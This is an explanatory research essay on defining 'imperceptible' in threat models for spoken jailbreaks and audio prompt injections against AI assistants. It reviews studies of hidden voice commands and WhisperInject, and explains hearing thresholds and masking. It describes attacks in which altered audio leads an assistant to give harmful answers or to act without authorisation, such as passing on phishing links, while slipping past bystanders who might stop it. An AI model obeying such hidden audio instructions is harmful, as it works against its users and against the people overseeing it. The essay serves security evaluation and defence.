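# What "imperceptible to humans" should mean in threat models for spoken jailbreaks of AI assistants

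## What is a spoken jailbreak, and when does it matter whether people can hear it?

A spoken jailbreak is an audio input that gets an AI assistant to do something harmful that it was trained to refuse. Often the audio is just a person speaking a carefully worded request. Sometimes an attacker alters a recording so that the assistant responds in a way nobody hearing the recording would expect. Researchers often describe these altered recordings as "imperceptible to humans". How much it matters whether people can hear the alteration depends on who the attacker is and who else is within earshot.

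### How a sound becomes an answer

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform. Every speech-language system (an AI assistant that takes spoken input) starts from this waveform.

In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns the waveform into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser may read the reply aloud. The language model receives only the transcript, including any mistakes, so it has no access to tone of voice, accent or background noise. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) still calls the cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. It also notes that the cascade discards intonation, which often conveys sarcasm, that errors compound from stage to stage, and that running several systems in series takes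 time.

An end-to-end system drops the compulsory transcript. An encoder converts the waveform into a shorter sequence of representations, which are either vectors of continuous numbers or tokens from a fixed codebook. An adapter then reshapes these so that the language model can take them in alongside text. In a simplified version of the notation that Arora and colleagues use, a model that takes in speech and writes text produces each new piece of text *t* as

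*t* = Seq(A₁(Enc(*x*)), A₂(*w*))

where *x* is the waveform, *w* is the text so far, A₁ and A₂ are the adapters for speech and text, and Seq is the language model. Anything in *x* that survives the encoder can influence *t*, whether or not it corresponds to a word. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, see a trade-off here. Continuous representations keep the nuances of a voice and give an attacker more to work with, while discrete tokens may throw away acoustic cues that matter for safety.

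The line between the two designs is not always clear. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) divide end-to-end models further into those that reason over audio and text together and those that treat speech tokens as their main input. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its matching cascade, as if it were transcribing internally and then answering, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. Commercial products also mix the designs. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* offers a single speech model, a chain of separate stages, and GPT-Live, a model that listens and speaks continuously while a separate backend does the reasoning.

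The design determines where safety training acts, and in a cascade it acts on text. If an altered recording causes the recogniser to transcribe a harmful request, the language model receives that request as text and can refuse it just as it could a typed one. The developer can also run policy checks on the transcript before the agent answers, as OpenAI suggests for this design.

In an end-to-end system, refusals that the model learned largely from text have to carry over to sound, and for clean speech they can do so well. When OpenAI converted its text safety tests to synthetic speech for the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the model avoided unsafe output 99% of the time with text and 100% with audio. The same document reports anecdotal evidence that safety weakened with poor-quality audio, background noise and echo, which are closer to the conditions that matter here. Aloufi and colleagues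 found systematic differences in refusal rates between spoken and written versions of requests in the two open models they tested.

One explanation is how closely the encoder's output matches the text on which the model learned to refuse. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless questions, spoken or written, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. For a model abbreviated AF3, the rate rose from 7.69% to 20.19% after training on a quarter of the spoken data, but fell to 2.12% after training on the same share as text. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text weakened refusals more than speech did, on average. The paper attributes the difference to the encoders, since AF3's places audio far from the region where refusal works, while Qwen's keeps it close. Two models are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a good reason not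 to assume that a safety-trained model is as safe with speech as it is with text.

A voice model that delegates work to another model can have safeguards in several places. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company trained the voice model to respond safely, and any work it delegates reflects the safety training of the model that does the work. Separate checks run on inputs and outputs during the conversation and can interrupt a reply or end the call. OpenAI tested audio-specific perturbations with these checks switched off but published no separate figures for those perturbations.

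### Jailbreaks, injections and the parts of a threat model

Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, which are instructions that a third party places in material the model processes for its user, such as a web page, an email or a recording. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, calling the third-party case "indirect prompt injection" and classing jailbreaks among direct prompting attacks.

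Injection works because language models receive instructions and data through one channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that current defences try to impose a distinction between the two on a technology that has none built in. Speech blurs the distinction further, since a single stretch of audio can contain both the user's request and the material the request is about.

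The difference matters for safety training because an injected instruction need not look harmful. "Forward my last email to this address" is something an assistant should do for its owner. If a stranger injects the same request, a model trained to refuse harmful content has no reason to refuse it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that responses under injection may comply with safety policies and still do damage. Jailbreaks and injections overlap, since a third party can also inject a jailbreak. But a study in which hidden audio triggers an unauthorised action does not by itself test whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

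Two more terms apply to altered audio, but not to a jailbreak that someone simply speaks aloud. The carrier is the ordinary recording or background sound that the attacker wants listeners to hear. The perturbation is what remains after subtracting the carrier from the altered audio, sample by sample.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, so that evaluators can judge a system's security against it. NIST lists four kinds of goal for attacks on generative AI: disrupting the service, making it perform wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use, which includes jailbreaking.

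Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows it fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and justifies white-box analysis as a test against the worst case. Attackers also differ in what they can do, whatever they know. They might be able to query the model, alter documents or recordings that it will later take in, tamper with its training data, or change the model itself.

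In the threat model that Chen and colleagues set out, the attacker wants the assistant to misbehave in a chosen way, for instance by passing on a phishing link or using a tool without authorisation. The attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, an assumption the researchers defend by pointing out that many providers publish these details or release closely related models. The attacker can change the audio data but can neither see nor control what the user says or types, and the user must not notice the attack. The label "white-box" is therefore incomplete, because it covers the attacker's knowledge of the model but not their ignorance of the conversation.

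### The attacker who is the user, and the attacker who is not

A teenager alone in a bedroom might try to get a phone's assistant to give instructions it ought to refuse by rephrasing the request, putting on a voice or playing a clip he found online. Nobody else can hear the attempt, so it doesn't matter whether it is audible to humans, though he may care whether the company's automated monitoring detects it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues see little need for stealth when the attacker and the user are the same person. Of the nine earlier attacks they compare, seven assume full control over the user's spoken instruction. They rate one of the nine as partly imperceptible and none as fully so.

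A third party is in a different position, because the sound may reach somebody who would object to it. That can happen by several routes:

- **A recording.** A manager asks an assistant to summarise a recorded meeting that a supplier sent over. The supplier has altered the file, and the manager may play it before or after uploading it.
- **A call.** A team meets online while an assistant takes notes. One participant's audio goes to the assistant and to every colleague's headphones.
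- **A loudspeaker.** A family watches a video in a room with a smart speaker. The soundtrack reaches the family and the device's microphone together.

The people in these scenes informally help defend the system. Someone who hears a strange voice giving orders to the smart speaker can stop the video, and a colleague who hears odd noises on a call can ask about them. To get past them, an attacker needs the sound to go unnoticed, which could mean that people do not hear it or that they hear it but do not find it suspicious.

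Even among third-party cases, the protection that human listeners provide varies a good deal. The manager might never play the recording, since the point of a summary is to avoid listening. Chen and colleagues describe self-hosted agents that fetch audio from web pages and messages on their own, possibly with no human listener. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the review company Yelp describes using the model to answer calls about reservations and food orders. A malicious caller to such a line is the user, but the victim is the restaurant, and there may be no employee listening. Identifying the attacker therefore gives only a rough idea of how much protection people provide, and one also has to ask whether anyone hears the sound before the assistant acts on it. Whether a threat model should also require stealth is a separate judgement.

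### Files, rooms and the units of sound

A sound's frequency is the number of times per second that its pressure wave repeats, measured in hertz (Hz). Listeners hear it mainly as pitch. Mains hum is around 50 or 60 Hz, and most of what makes speech intelligible lies below about 8,000 Hz (8 kHz). Sound from roughly 16 to 20 kHz is called near-ultrasound. Some people, mostly young, can hear it if it is loud enough.

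The sampling rate of a digital recording is the number of measurements per second. A recording can represent only frequencies below half that rate. The sample code in OpenAI's guide uses 24,000 samples per second, so a file at that rate is limited to frequencies below 12 kHz and cannot contain near-ultrasound.

Sound pressure level, in dB SPL, describes how strong a sound is at a given place. It compares the measured pressure *p* with a reference of 20 micropascals, close to the faintest pressure that a young adult with good hearing detects at middle frequencies:

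level = 20 × log₁₀(*p* / 20 micropascals)

A tenfold increase in sound pressure adds 20 dB. Conversation at a distance of a metre is about 60 dB SPL, a thousand times the reference pressure. Zero dB SPL is the reference pressure itself, not silence. A reported level should include where it was measured, because the same loudspeaker produces one level at the sofa and another at the kitchen door.

A digital file has no sound pressure level until someone plays it. It stores numbers that are meaningful only relative to the largest number the format allows. The level at a listener's ear depends on the volume setting, the loudspeaker or headphones, the distance and the room. The same recording might reach 45 dB SPL from a phone across a table and 75 dB SPL from a living-room stereo. Turning up the volume raises the carrier and the perturbation together, so the level of each changes but the ratio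 between them stays roughly the same. If a study reports only that ratio, readers can't tell how loud either part was for any listener.

Attacks delivered as files and attacks played over the air need separate evidence. Audio sent as a file reaches the system largely intact, apart from any compression by the service. Over the air, the loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies poorly, walls add echoes, other noises mix in, and the microphone adds distortion. An attack that works from a file may fail across a room, and an alteration that listeners miss over headphones may sound different from a loudspeaker. Calls fall between these cases because the audio travels digitally, but the calling software compresses it and often suppresses noise.

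### From speech recognisers to assistants

Concern about hidden audio predates today's AI assistants. Between about 2016 and 2019, attackers usually tried to make a speech recogniser produce a false transcript. NIST cites work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who showed that an attacker could take an existing waveform and produce a very similar one that a recogniser would transcribe as any text the attacker chose. The voice assistants of those years mostly matched transcripts to a limited set of commands. A hidden phrase might place a call or open a website, but the attacker had no trained refusal to overcome.

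That changed as language models began to take in sound directly. In August 2024 OpenAI described GPT‑4o as a single neural network for text, images and audio, and by July 2026 the company was making GPT-Live-1 the default voice model for its paying users. These systems compose open-ended replies, so an attacker must now shape a whole response, whereas causing a wrong transcript used to be enough. Chen and colleagues point out that a third party also controls only part of what the model receives. The potential harm has grown, since some assistants can send email or use other software. Luo and colleagues judge research on attacks to be mature and defences underdeveloped. Listening tests from the earlier period are still relevant because human hearing has not changed. Attack success rates from that period are poor evidence about today's assistants, because the earlier recognisers only transcribed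 speech and attacks did not have to overcome refusals.

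## What can "imperceptible" mean?

Suppose an attacker alters a recording of a woman asking, "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?", and the alteration adds a faint hiss behind her voice. Whether the alteration is imperceptible depends on what the word means. Researchers have used it, and similar words such as "hidden" and "stealthy", for at least five different claims, only some of which are true of this clip.

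### Five claims about one clip

The strictest claim is that the altered audio is **undetectable**, meaning that listeners who try to tell it from the original do no better than chance, within a stated margin. If they hear both versions and have to pick the altered one, chance is 50%. The Leeds clip fails this test because anyone who plays the two versions in turn will hear silence in the woman's pauses in one and hiss in the other.

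A weaker claim is that the alteration goes **unnoticed**, meaning that a person who hears only the altered version is no more likely to think something is wrong than a person who hears only the original. The Leeds clip may well pass as a voice message, since people expect some hiss from a phone, but it would be less likely to pass as the opening of a professionally produced podcast. Whether an alteration goes unnoticed depends on the setting as well as the sound, and can only be tested on listeners who haven't been warned.

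Some attacks are **heard but not understood**. People hear the sound that carries the attack but don't recognise it as speech, so they don't know it contains an instruction. The hiss in the Leeds clip meets this definition because it is audible but sounds only like hiss.

A **recognisable carrier** means that listeners still understand the innocent message, whether or not they notice something wrong with the sound. The Leeds clip easily meets this standard, and would still meet it with much more hiss.

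Finally, the sound may have **acceptable quality**, meaning listeners rate it at or above a threshold. A faint hiss probably passes, depending on the threshold the researchers choose.

So the same clip is perceptible under the strictest definition but imperceptible under two or more of the others. Chen and colleagues rated one earlier attack as partly imperceptible, but readers could not tell from that label alone which of these properties the attack had.

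### Which claims follow from which

An undetectable alteration also goes unnoticed, because someone who cannot find the difference with the original at hand cannot find it without the original. The carrier also stays recognisable and its quality acceptable, if both were true of the original. If the woman mumbled into a bad microphone, she is just as hard to follow after an undetectable alteration.

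These inferences hold only for the same kind of listener and playback. A teenager with good headphones might distinguish two clips that middle-aged volunteers on laptop speakers can't tell apart.

Nobody hears an undetectable alteration, so it does not count as "heard but not understood". It still gives the attacker the same benefit, because nobody understands an instruction hidden in it.

None of the other implications holds, and the invented clips below are counterexamples. If a row has a "yes" in one column and a "no" in another, the claim marked "yes" does not imply the claim marked "no".

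| Altered clip | Undetectable | Unnoticed | Heard but not understood | Recognisable carrier | Acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change that nobody can find, even beside the original | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The Leeds question as a voice message with a faint hiss | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A film scene with an added line in which a character gives her phone the attacker's command | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
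| The Leeds question under a loud buzz | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| A spoken price changed smoothly from "fifteen" to "fifty" | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| A message that now sounds like a bad phone line | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clear speech with a slight, odd warble | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A burst of noise that only the assistant understands | no | no | yes | no | no |

Everyone hears and understands the command in the film scene, but nobody minds because film characters talk to their phones all the time. The altered price sounds natural, but the original message is gone. The person who gets the crackly message would rate its sound quality low if asked, but she suspects nothing because she has had plenty of bad calls. The warble is pleasant enough to earn a good rating but strange enough to make someone ask what it was.

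An attacker needs the sound to go unnoticed by the family with the smart speaker or the colleagues on a call. Of the other four claims, only undetectability guarantees that. A study that measures recognition, understanding or quality does not establish whether people would notice the sound. Readers can tell what a study measured from the question its listeners answered.

### Commands that people heard but could not understand

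The first hidden commands for phone assistants were plainly audible. In 2015 Tavish Vaidya and others showed that phones could recognise commands that people took for noise. In a follow-up, *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) measured how much of such commands people understood. They tested phones in a conference room, playing the commands well above conversation level.

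To test understanding, the researchers paid online workers to transcribe the clips. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript had the same meaning as the command, without knowing whether the worker had heard a distorted or normal version. "Activate airplane functionality" counted as understanding "turn on airplane mode". This lenient standard made the attack look less successful, because it counted more transcripts as understood.

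When commands were made without inside knowledge of the recogniser, workers' ability to understand them varied widely. Workers understood the distorted "OK Google" 22% of the time, against 89% for the normal version. For "turn on airplane mode" the figures were 24% and 69%. But they understood the distorted "call 911" 94% of the time, against 87% for normal speech. The researchers had chosen that clip because they thought it unintelligible, and they admitted they were wrong. They suggested that American listeners may be primed to recognise such a common phrase. Attackers evidently can't reliably judge what other people will understand.

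Carlini and colleagues did far better with full knowledge of an older open-source recogniser. They judged that workers had understood only 1 of 377 transcribed clips, compared with 74% for a naturally spoken phrase. They also placed a distorted phrase between two ordinary spoken ones and asked workers for a transcript. Only 24% tried to write down the distorted part, and the researchers concluded that most people did not believe it was speech. That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because a worker who heard a garbled voice but couldn't make out a word might also have left the space blank.

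Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, retested this most successful kind of clip with easier questions. They argued that transcription is a demanding test because people often know more about what they perceive than they can report. They ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online, and gave listeners two possible answers to each question, so guessing would yield 50% correct.

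In one experiment, listeners heard a distorted phrase played forwards and the same clip played backwards, and correctly chose the one that contained English 70.6% of the time. When they heard one clip at a time and had to label it as speech or not, accuracy was 62.2%. Other listeners heard a familiar phrase without its last word, such as "laughter is the best", and picked the correct missing word in 67.6% of trials. In a repeat of that experiment that showed the two options only after the clip had finished, people who played the clip just once were still right 69.8% of the time. In the last experiment, the clips contained simple sums like "six minus two", which listeners usually can't solve if they miss a word, and they chose the right answer 64.6% of the time.

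These listeners had help that a bystander would lack. The experimenters told them that the clips contained hidden English, most of the phrases were well known, and the clips for the missing-word task came from the 20 phrases that earlier listeners had found easiest to identify as speech. The experiments therefore don't show that a bystander would understand a hidden command, but they do undermine the inference that if nobody could transcribe a clip, nobody heard it as speech.

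Listeners may also be able to defend themselves if they understand only part of a command. Lepori and Firestone describe a phone owner who hears mostly nonsense but catches "9-1-1" and realises what the phone is about to do. Even an owner who understands none of it may wonder why a video has started making that noise, and turn it off.

### WhisperInject: from imperceptible to recognisable

In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe WhisperInject, a jailbreak in which people hear an ordinary sentence, such as a question about the weather, while the model gives a harmful answer. In the 2025 version of the paper, they claimed that listeners could not perceive the alteration to the audio, but they have since revised that claim.

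By February 2026 the researchers had softened the abstract, which now described audio that remains intelligible to human listeners, but the older claim remained in the appendices. There they compared plots of the original and altered sound, found them very similar, and suggested that the alteration could evade human detection. Plots can't establish whether people would notice the alteration, because a difference that looks small in a plot may be easy to hear.

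The February version also contained the instructions for the six people who judged the clips. The instructions, headed "Audio Imperceptibility Assessment", asked whether a clip sounded like "Can you tell me a positive statement?" Judges were to listen once, using headphones in a quiet room, and attend to the content rather than the pronunciation. Someone who heard the sentence through heavy static could truthfully answer yes, so the question tested whether the carrier was recognisable, not imperceptibility.

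Another result in that version suggests that listeners' answers revealed little about how much the perturbation had degraded the audio. Dingeto and colleagues tried three sizes of perturbation and calculated an intelligibility score for each, on a measure that gives identical audio a score of 1. The average fell from about 0.70 for the smallest perturbation to 0.59 for the largest, but listeners recognised the sentence 100% of the time at all three sizes.

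The judges also knew from the question which sentence to expect, and people can make out a garbled clip more easily when they know what it is meant to say. Carlini and colleagues had guarded against this by never giving a worker both the normal and the distorted version of the same command.

The listeners' unanimous yes is therefore evidence that the carrier stayed recognisable to people who already had the words in front of them. People who heard the clip without seeing the words might have done worse. Asking listeners to write down what they heard, without giving them the sentence first, would have been a harder and more informative test.

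A score of 100% also looks more precise than it is. Six people can give many answers, but those answers aren't independent, because someone who makes out the sentence once will probably make it out again. If we count people instead of answers, six perfect scores out of six are compatible, at 95% confidence, with only about 61% of the wider population scoring perfectly.

More listeners and an open question would fix those problems, but this still would not be a test of the 2025 claim. Listeners did not have to compare a clip with its original, say whether anything sounded odd, or rate the quality, so the Leeds question under a loud buzz would also have earned full marks.

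The distinction affects the danger the paper describes. In its opening scenario, altered audio in a viral video compromises devices near the viewers. Viewers could stop the video, so the scenario depends on their not noticing the alteration. They might not, because people put up with a lot of bad sound in online videos. But that is a guess, and testing whether people can recognise a sentence doesn't check it.

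### An attack that people are allowed to hear

Zhang, Mi and colleagues make a more modest claim for their attack, T-SemAttack, in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (November 2026). The attack makes speech-language systems misunderstand what a speaker said, so it is not a jailbreak. The researchers say explicitly that they never aimed to make the noise imperceptible. They want people to be able to go on using the recording normally, and they compare the noise to that of a café or a street where people hold conversations.

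Their listening study measured this more modest property directly. Twenty volunteers heard four sentences, each altered by T-SemAttack and by two earlier methods, and rated the altered clips against the originals from 0 to 5. T-SemAttack's mean ratings were 4.32 for whether the words still matched, 3.87 for whether the voice still sounded like the same person, and 3.01 for overall sound quality, which included noise and distortion. The two earlier methods scored 2.67 and 2.63 for quality.

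The content rating is decent evidence that the carrier is recognisable, at least for these four sentences, but the evidence for acceptable quality is weaker. Zhang and colleagues follow earlier research in treating a score above 3 as acceptable, and their mean is 3.01. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.73 to 3.29, so the true mean could easily be below 3. The threshold also applies only if the earlier research used the same scale, since 3 is the midpoint of the conventional 1-to-5 scale but above the midpoint of a 0-to-5 scale.

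These ratings don't suggest that the noise would go unnoticed, and the researchers' threat model doesn't require that. They assume a defender who can detect the noise and will try to remove it, and they found that denoising and other processing did not fully undo the attack. They add that some recordings, such as those kept for legal proceedings, cannot simply be made again. The argument is reasonable for that kind of archive, because hearing the noise does not restore an accurate transcript. It applies poorly to a smart speaker in a living room, where people who hear the noise can still intervene.

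## What determines whether a person can hear a sound?

A woman might hear her phone buzz in a silent bedroom but miss the same buzz in the kitchen while the kettle boils. Her grandfather might miss it in both rooms. Hearing scientists describe such differences with two thresholds. The threshold in quiet is the lowest level at which a listener can detect a tone when no other sound is present. The masking threshold is the lowest level at which a listener can detect a sound when another sound is present.

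### The threshold in quiet

A person's chance of hearing a tone increases gradually as the tone gets louder. If an audiologist plays the same faint tone a hundred times at unpredictable moments and asks a listener to press a button whenever she hears it, the listener will catch some and miss others. When the audiologist repeats the test at other levels, the share the listener catches rises with level from almost none to almost all, along an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. The listener's threshold is the level at which this curve reaches a chosen share, often 50%.

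A listener can sometimes hear a sound below her threshold, and repeating the sound makes this more likely. Suppose she hears 10% of tones at 7 dB SPL, 50% at 10 dB SPL and 90% at 13 dB SPL. Her threshold, the level at which she hears half the tones, is 10 dB SPL. If the 7 dB tone is played ten times and her chance of hearing it is independent each time, the probability that she hears it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

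The measured threshold also depends on how the audiologist runs the test. Some people press the button at the slightest suspicion and others wait until they are sure, so careful testers include trials with no tone and count the false alarms. Alternatively, they play a tone in one of two intervals and ask which one contained it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the threshold has to be set at a higher percentage of correct answers. Shortening a tone from 200 milliseconds to 20 raises the threshold by about 10 dB. Thresholds also tend to be 6 to 10 dB lower when people face a loudspeaker than when they wear a headphone over one ear, partly because they can use both ears and partly because a covered ear picks up more of the body's own noise, such as the heartbeat. *A Psychoacoustic Quality Criterion for Path-Traced Sound Propagation* (2022) notes that the threshold in quiet can be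 regarded as a special case of masking, with that internal noise as the masker.

Frequency matters more than any of this. Audio engineers often use an approximation by the acoustician Ernst Terhardt, in which *f* is the frequency in kHz and *T* is the threshold in dB SPL:

*T* = 3.64 / *f*^0.8 − 6.5 × exp(−0.6 × (*f* − 3.3)²) + 0.001 × *f*⁴

The first term raises the threshold at low frequencies. The second lowers it around 3.3 kHz, where the ear is most sensitive, and the third raises it steeply at high frequencies.

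| Part of the formula | 1 kHz | 4 kHz | 16 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Second term | −0.3 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| Third term | 0.0 | 0.3 | 65.5 |
| Threshold (dB SPL) | 3.4 | −3.4 | 65.9 |

The threshold at 4 kHz is negative because people can detect pressures smaller than the 20-micropascal reference. According to the formula, a tone at 16 kHz needs nearly 3,000 times as much pressure to be heard as one at 4 kHz, though individuals differ widely at such high frequencies.

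Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, describe the curve as representative of a young listener with acute hearing. They also warn that it applies to pure tones, whereas the noise that audio compression adds usually covers many frequencies at once. The warning also applies to altered recordings, because a perturbation need not be a pure tone.

### How much listeners differ

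Audiologists usually report thresholds in dB HL ("hearing level"), the difference between a person's threshold and a standard reference for young, healthy ears at the same frequency. Someone with a threshold of 20 dB HL needs a tone 20 dB stronger than the reference to hear it.

Even young people with normal hearing differ on this scale. *Auditory Tests for Characterizing Hearing Deficits in Listeners With Various Hearing Abilities* includes results for 11 of them, whose thresholds at lower frequencies ranged from −5 dB HL at the 5th percentile to 10 dB HL at the 95th. At higher frequencies the range was −10 to 10 dB HL, so the least sensitive listeners needed about ten times as much sound pressure as the most sensitive. In a group of 11, these percentiles are roughly the best and worst individuals, and a larger sample would probably include more extreme ones.

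This spread makes it hard to generalize about what "people" can hear. Half of all listeners have a threshold below the median, so among four people with unrelated hearing abilities, the chance that at least one is more sensitive than the median is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. Someone in a family with a smart speaker could easily hear a sound that the typical listener just misses.

Age shifts the whole distribution. The international standard ISO 7029 gives the median loss relative to an 18-year-old, and *Audiometric Findings in Senior Adults of 80 Years and Older* sets out its formula:

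median loss = α × (*Y* − 18)^β

Here *Y* is age in years, and α and β depend on sex and frequency. If β were 2, for example, a typical 58-year-old would have lost four times as many decibels of hearing as a typical 38-year-old, because twice as many years would have passed since age 18.

Among older people who still hear well, age can have a modest effect on hearing at the frequencies that matter most for speech. In *How age and linguistic competence alter the interplay of perceptual and cognitive factors*, older volunteers had thresholds about 7 dB poorer than young adults' at frequencies up to 3 kHz. *Age-Related Differences in Lexical Access Relate to Speech Recognition in Noise* reports average thresholds of 3.2 dB HL for younger listeners and 8.4 dB HL for older ones across four frequencies from 500 Hz to 4 kHz, with most of the age-related change at 4 kHz and above.

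Both studies excluded older people whose hearing had declined beyond a set limit, so they understate the difference between generations. *Trends in prevalence of hearing loss in adults in the USA 1999–2018* uses a broader sample from a national health survey. Even among adults with no sign of ear disease, hearing thresholds rose with age at every frequency tested, from 500 Hz to 8 kHz, and tended to be higher than the ISO values for the same age and sex.

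### Quiet is not the same as inaudible

Loudness is how strong a sound seems to the person hearing it. One sound can seem much louder than another at the same sound pressure level, because the ear is more sensitive to some frequencies than others.

To measure how loudness depends on frequency, researchers play a 1 kHz tone at a fixed level and ask listeners to adjust a tone at another frequency until the two seem equally loud. Joining the matching levels across frequencies gives an equal-loudness contour. A sound's loudness level, in phons, is the level in dB SPL of the 1 kHz tone that sounds equally loud. On the 40-phon contour, a 100 Hz tone has to be at about 64 dB SPL to sound as loud as a 1 kHz tone at 40 dB SPL, while a 4 kHz tone needs only about 37 dB SPL.

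Phons rank sounds by loudness but don't say how many times louder one is than another. For that, researchers use sones. A sound at 40 phons has a loudness of 1 sone, and each further 10 phons roughly doubles it:

loudness in sones = 2^((phons − 40) / 10)

At 64 dB SPL, a 100 Hz tone has a loudness level of about 40 phons, or 1 sone. A 1 kHz tone at the same sound pressure level has a loudness level of 64 phons, or about 5.3 sones, so it seems about five times as loud. The formula for converting phons to sones works only from about 40 phons upwards. Below that, loudness falls faster than the formula predicts.

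The international standards body ISO (2023) publishes standard equal-loudness contours as ISO 226. They apply to pure tones coming from straight ahead, heard with both ears by people aged 18 to 25 with healthy hearing. Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024), in *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition*, recount that researchers reported significant errors in the contours in 1985 and that the full revision took 18 years. Japan led that revision and supplied about 40% of the data, according to the Japanese research institute AIST (2003). The 2023 edition differs from the 2003 edition by no more than 0.6 dB, according to ISO.

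Equal-loudness contours are least certain for very faint sounds. ISO provides values below 20 phons for information only, because experimental data are limited. Its separate standard on hearing thresholds is a better starting point for judging whether a sound is audible, because loudness contours describe sounds that people can hear.

How loud a noise sounds also depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it covers. Painter and Spanias describe experiments in which researchers widened a noise's bandwidth while keeping its total level constant. The noise sounded equally loud up to a certain bandwidth, then louder as the bandwidth increased further.

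"Quiet" describes loudness, while "inaudible" means that the listener does not detect the sound. A ticking watch on a bedside table is quiet, but it can keep someone awake. Likewise, if listeners in a study rate an alteration as "very quiet", they have heard it. A 16 kHz tone at 55 dB SPL is only slightly weaker than conversation, yet it lies below the threshold in Terhardt's formula. Readers therefore can't tell from a low sound meter reading whether a sound was audible unless they also know its frequency and what else was audible at the time.

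### Masking and critical bands

*Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (Balazs, Holighaus and colleagues, 2016) defines masking as the increase in one sound's detection threshold caused by another sound. If the quietest phone buzz a woman can hear is 10 dB SPL in silence and 35 dB SPL beside a boiling kettle, the kettle produces 25 dB of masking.

How much one sound masks another depends largely on how close they are in frequency, because different frequencies move different parts of the inner ear. Sound entering the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid, sets off a travelling wave along the basilar membrane, which is about 35 mm long. High frequencies move the membrane most near the entrance, and low frequencies move it most near the far end. About 3,500 inner hair cells along the membrane turn this movement into nerve signals. Two sounds of similar frequency move the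 same stretch of membrane, so the stronger can mask the weaker, while sounds far apart in frequency mostly excite different hair cells.

The ear therefore behaves roughly like a row of overlapping filters, each letting through a limited range of frequencies called a critical band. Researchers can measure a band's width by placing a faint noise between two louder tones and moving the tones apart. Painter and Spanias explain that the noise stays equally hard to detect while both tones are within the critical band, then quickly becomes easier to hear once they move outside it. The width at which this change occurs corresponds to the width at which the noise in the earlier experiment begins to sound louder.

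A common approximation for the width, with *f* again in kHz, is

critical bandwidth in Hz = 25 + 75 × (1 + 1.4 × *f*²)^0.69

This gives bands about 162 Hz wide at 1 kHz and 685 Hz wide at 4 kHz. Balazs and colleagues also give a formula, based on masking experiments, that produces narrower bands of about 133 and 456 Hz at the same frequencies. The bands have no fixed edges in the ear, but engineers give them edges because calculations need them.

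The Bark scale, named after the physicist Heinrich Barkhausen, measures frequency in critical bands. One Bark corresponds to about 1.3 mm of basilar membrane. To convert from kHz:

*z* = 13 × arctan(0.76 × *f*) + 3.5 × arctan((*f* / 7.5)²)

A 1 kHz tone lies at about 8.5 Bark and a 4 kHz tone at about 17.3.

The kind of sound also matters, because noise masks a tone much better than a tone masks noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias cite, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB SPL just masked a tone at 76 dB SPL in the same critical band, a gap of 4 dB. In another, a tone at 80 dB SPL could mask a narrow band of noise only up to 56 dB SPL, a gap of 24 dB. This makes the faint hiss behind the woman asking about the weather in Leeds harder to mask. The vowels in her question consist largely of separate tones, and her voice provides no masking at all during her pauses.

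Listeners also differ in how much noise masks a sound. The 11 young people who took the hearing tests also had to detect tones in noise, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of their thresholds were 9 or 10 dB apart. Damage to the cochlea tends to widen the ear's filters, so more of the background sound contributes to masking. An older person may therefore miss a faint sound in a noisy room both because their threshold in quiet is higher and because masking is stronger.

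### How the MPEG-1 model calculates a masking threshold

Engineers have used these findings in software since the 1980s, mainly to shrink music files. Compression introduces errors, which listeners would hear as noise. Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues explain in *Perceptual Audio Coding* (2025) that designers shape this noise in time and frequency so that, where possible, it stays below the music's masking threshold. The best-known result is the mp3 format, part of the MPEG-1 standard, and they estimate that over a trillion mp3 files and streams exist.

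MPEG-1 includes two models of hearing. Model 1 is simpler and shows the logic more clearly, although the standard recommends model 2 for mp3. Painter and Spanias work through model 1 for a piece of pop music. Baldussi's *Digital Audio* (1995) reproduces an annex from the later MPEG-2 standard that repeats the calculation for lower sampling rates.

The program first cuts the recording into short slices. For CD-quality sound, each slice contains 512 samples and lasts about 12 milliseconds. A Fourier transform converts the slice into a spectrum, which gives the strength of the sound at frequencies about 86 Hz apart. The program then expresses these strengths in dB SPL. A file has no sound pressure level until someone plays it, so the program has to use a convention. In Painter and Spanias's version, a tone at the maximum digital level counts as roughly 90 dB SPL.

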